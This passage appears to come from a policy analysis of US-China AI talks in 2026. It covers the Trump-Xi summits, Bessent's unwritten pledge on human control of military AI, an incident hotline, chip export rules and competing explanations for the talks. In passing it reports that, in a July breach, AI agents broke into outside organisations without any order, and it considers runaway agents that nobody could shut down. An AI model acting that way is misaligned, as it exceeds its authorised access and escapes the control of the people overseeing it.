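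Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

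Bessent gave two versions of the pledge in the same interview. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions", and in the other, neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would allow a swarm of drones to pick its own targets after a commander orders an attack, but the first might not.

Neither version is in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but that statement was a joint text endorsed by both leaders.

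A human can also be involved without having much control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain with humans. The Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent described it, does not define those decisions.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
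|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet; Bessent spoke of keeping models from nonstate actors | Agreement on a dialogue between the governments |
| Washington, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by" November; a channel for "SI incidents" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in" November; a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | No written account by the next day; Bessent described a military pledge on television | AI to remain under human control; no military pledge |

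ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts side by side. They are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term. According to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, and the Chinese list of results refers to AI throughout.

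The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it is a reason for caution about the military pledge. In September the White House announced an agreement on wording, but the text China published a day later did not use that wording. In November an American official announced an agreement about weapons that does not appear in the published Chinese account. Xi may well have agreed to both in conversation, but without a shared text, Beijing can later say it agreed to less.

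Calling AI "super intelligence" is not a reframing in Entman's sense, because it points to no new problem, cause or remedy. In American usage the term now covers everything from customer-service chatbots to systems that far exceed human abilities. Counts of the term in American documents from the autumn of 2026 would therefore give the false impression of a sudden official interest in superintelligence. The new usage also makes the first existential question harder to ask, because an American official who proposed limits on building "super intelligence" would seem to be proposing limits on all AI.

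### What stayed the same

On 23 June, between the first and second summits, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he placed this risk above safety and job losses. He also said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead".

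Bessent went further in early September, about two weeks before he negotiated the incident channel. He said at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), also published by ChinaTechNews.com, reports both remarks. The first closely resembles "nothing else matters", the phrase Axios had used to sum up the views of Biden's advisers.

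Trump was less interested in the talks than his treasury secretary was. The day after Xi's visit ended, he said the Chinese wanted to "stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". He said the leaders had not spent much time on the subject and that he did not want to "integrate" AI work with China's. Several American AI executives had called for slowing down that month, but Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the APEC summit in November, he rejected "anything to control or stifle" AI, calling it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch.

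The United States tightened its chip policy on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. The new rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres outside China, which they had been able to do without buying the chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rules followed a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese spying, which Beijing called a smear. The scandal had exposed disagreements within the administration over chips, and it may have influenced the rules as much as a general belief in the race did.

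The day before, the State Department had announced a declaration by the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA paraphrased a Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, as replying that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field.

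Bessent also reported that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own. The low orders are some evidence that China is not sprinting towards AGI. But Chinese labs could rent better chips abroad until November, which gave them another reason not to buy H200s. Their orders in the months after the new rules should be more informative.

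Beijing did not offer to limit its own AI development either. Both governments agreed to exchange information, and neither agreed to build less.

### The five questions in the talks

| Question | What the governments agreed or said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Should anyone build systems that may escape human control? | Xi's call for AI to remain under human control | Whether to refrain from building anything |
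| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and who consents? | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Any level of risk, and any role for other countries |
| What would trigger a stop? | A channel for incidents; a planned exchange of testing methods | A definition of an incident, and any result that would halt a model |
| How could rivals verify restraint? | Nothing | Monitoring of the military pledge, and any limit on development to verify |
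| What follows if one side wins? | Nothing agreed | What the winner would do and what the loser could expect |

The incident channel comes closest to addressing the third question, but it would operate after something had gone wrong. It could keep the two governments from going to war over a runaway agent, which would be a considerable achievement. But it would not have prevented the agents from escaping, and it would do little about a system that nobody could shut down.

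The exchange of testing methods could eventually matter more. Two governments that want to stop at the same point need a common way to tell when they have reached it, and shared tests would be a start. In November, Bessent was still describing the exchange as something he expected.

Officials discussed the fifth question outside the agreements. Bessent's phrase "no day after tomorrow" implies that a Chinese victory would end everything that matters. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in September that the "fairness" the two countries had promised each other meant rejecting a zero-sum game and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, published in a paid Chinese supplement in the Los Angeles Times. Wang was describing the whole relationship, but if the principle applied to AI, it would rule out seeking the decisive strategic advantage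 that some Americans hope for. It would also suit China, which American officials describe as behind.

### Chinese views of the race

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes the most direct Chinese case for giving up the language of a race. Xiao argues that this language hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on shared research, talent and supply chains. In Xiao's view, it also rewards speed over safety, makes sharing information politically sensitive, and leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. A politician who proposes cooperation then appears to be conceding an advantage.

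Xiao proposes separating "the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities," without asking the two countries to stop competing. Xiao suggests starting with small steps: technical exchanges on testing, exercises that simulate system failures, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain.

The governments have agreed to the last of these and said they expect to begin the first. They did so while American officials were still talking about winning, which counts against the idea that race language has to go before any cooperation can start. But Xiao's argument about political cost fits Trump's behaviour well. After agreeing to the dialogue, he played it down to reporters and accused China of trying to hold America back. If he has to talk like that about a hotline, he would find it much harder to defend inspections.

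The Chinese participant who complained to Samm Sacks in Shanghai in July 2025 about the opening of the American AI Action Plan described a similar problem for safety advocates in China. If Washington says it wants to dominate, a Chinese official who proposes slowing down can look naive or disloyal. This is a single remark, reported secondhand. Even if American language did set Chinese safety advocates back, Xi himself was calling for AI to remain under human control sixteen months later.

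The American model Mythos gave Chinese officials a reason to talk with the United States, but it also gave Chinese companies a reason to work faster. A ChinaFile contributor describes concern in China about the country's cyber defences and renewed urgency to develop comparable offensive tools. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that winners and losers would depend on who took the lead in building a new generation of such systems.

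Each side also interpreted the talks as part of the race, taking the other's willingness to negotiate as a sign of weakness. In June Bessent said that China wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

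### Why the governments talked

Four explanations for the talks are worth comparing, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Officials describe AI as a shared danger first, then make new offers, including on chips | Race language continued, and chip controls became stricter |
| Incidents | New offers follow alarming events and deal with them | Talks followed Mythos; an incident channel followed the July breach |
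| Trade truce | AI talks depend on trade talks and cost neither side much | The AI results came from summits that also dealt with trade, and they were cheap |
| Leaders' relations | Agreements come from the two presidents, often unwritten, with little progress between meetings | An unwritten military pledge, and a channel not working after seven weeks |

The order of events gives the least support to the explanation that American officials had changed how they framed AI. Bessent ranked China's progress above every other risk a month after the governments had agreed to talk, and he repeated the point shortly before he negotiated the channel. His fullest statement about shared risks came in November, after the September agreement that a change in framing would have to explain. At most, American officials began to describe AI as a shared risk as well as a race. Bessent could hold both views,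 as could many of the Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

The talks are weak evidence about what a real change in framing would do, because Washington did not attempt one. They show that two governments can agree to a hotline while calling each other rivals, but not whether an American president who stopped speaking of victory would get more from Beijing or offer it more.

Incidents explain the content of the agreements better. In May, Bessent said the aim was to keep models away from nonstate actors. Agents then broke into outside organisations without anyone ordering them to, and by September the governments were setting up a channel for incidents. The change closely fits the July breach, though hotlines are so familiar from the Cold War that diplomats might have proposed one anyway. Mythos also fits the timing of the May agreement. It was a warning about what a model could do, and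 no disaster had yet occurred.

The trade truce explains much of the timing. It was due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027 around the time of Xi's visit. Bessent handled both trade and AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argued that Xi's aims in May were to prolong the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If Beijing hoped that talking about AI would prevent stricter chip rules, it had failed by 16 November. Xi kept talking, perhaps to prevent further rules. But a wish for calm trade relations does not explain why the two sides chose to discuss AI incidents rather than another subject, such as more soybean purchases.

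The personal relationship between Trump and Xi explains the form of the talks' results. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An unwritten pledge may not outlast the leaders who made it. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting their friendliest of the year but thought it would not change America's basic choice to compete. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, he warned against "excessive illusions" about summits.

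Bessent's explanation that the United States could talk because it was ahead has some outside support from Kyle Chan, who thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. If so, the race frame helped the talks as well as obstructing them, because a president who believes he is winning is freer to be friendly. But talks that depend on this confidence are fragile. Trump could become unwilling to talk if a Chinese model overtook the best American ones, which is when the competition would be most dangerous.

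The explanation that best fits the evidence is that alarming events gave the talks their subject, while the truce and the two leaders provided the occasions. Before the INF Treaty, Gorbachev accepted inspections that the Soviet government had previously refused. Neither the US nor China made a comparable concession.

### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in a panel discussion reported by VOA that September's limited results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. In his view, the United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

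The outcome in Shenzhen mostly supports his view. The meeting added an unwritten pledge about military decisions, and the channel from September was not working when the leaders met. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough there either, but argued that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The two views differ over what happens next. Details such as a written definition of an incident, named officials at each end of the channel, or a joint text of the military pledge would help to decide between them.

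As of 4 December 2026, the next opportunity for talks was the G20 summit in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington was trimming the agenda and treating the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from the German investor site aktiencheck.de, gives the dates as 14 and 15 December and lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the expected subjects. It also reports that China had just announced export controls on certain walking robots and that restrictions on some AI products were expected to follow.

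The trade truce expires less than four weeks after the Miami meeting. If it lapses and the two governments still staff the incident channel and exchange tests, they will have shown that they want the AI talks for their own sake. If they stop using the channel when the trade talks stop, they probably agreed to it as part of the deal for the truce.
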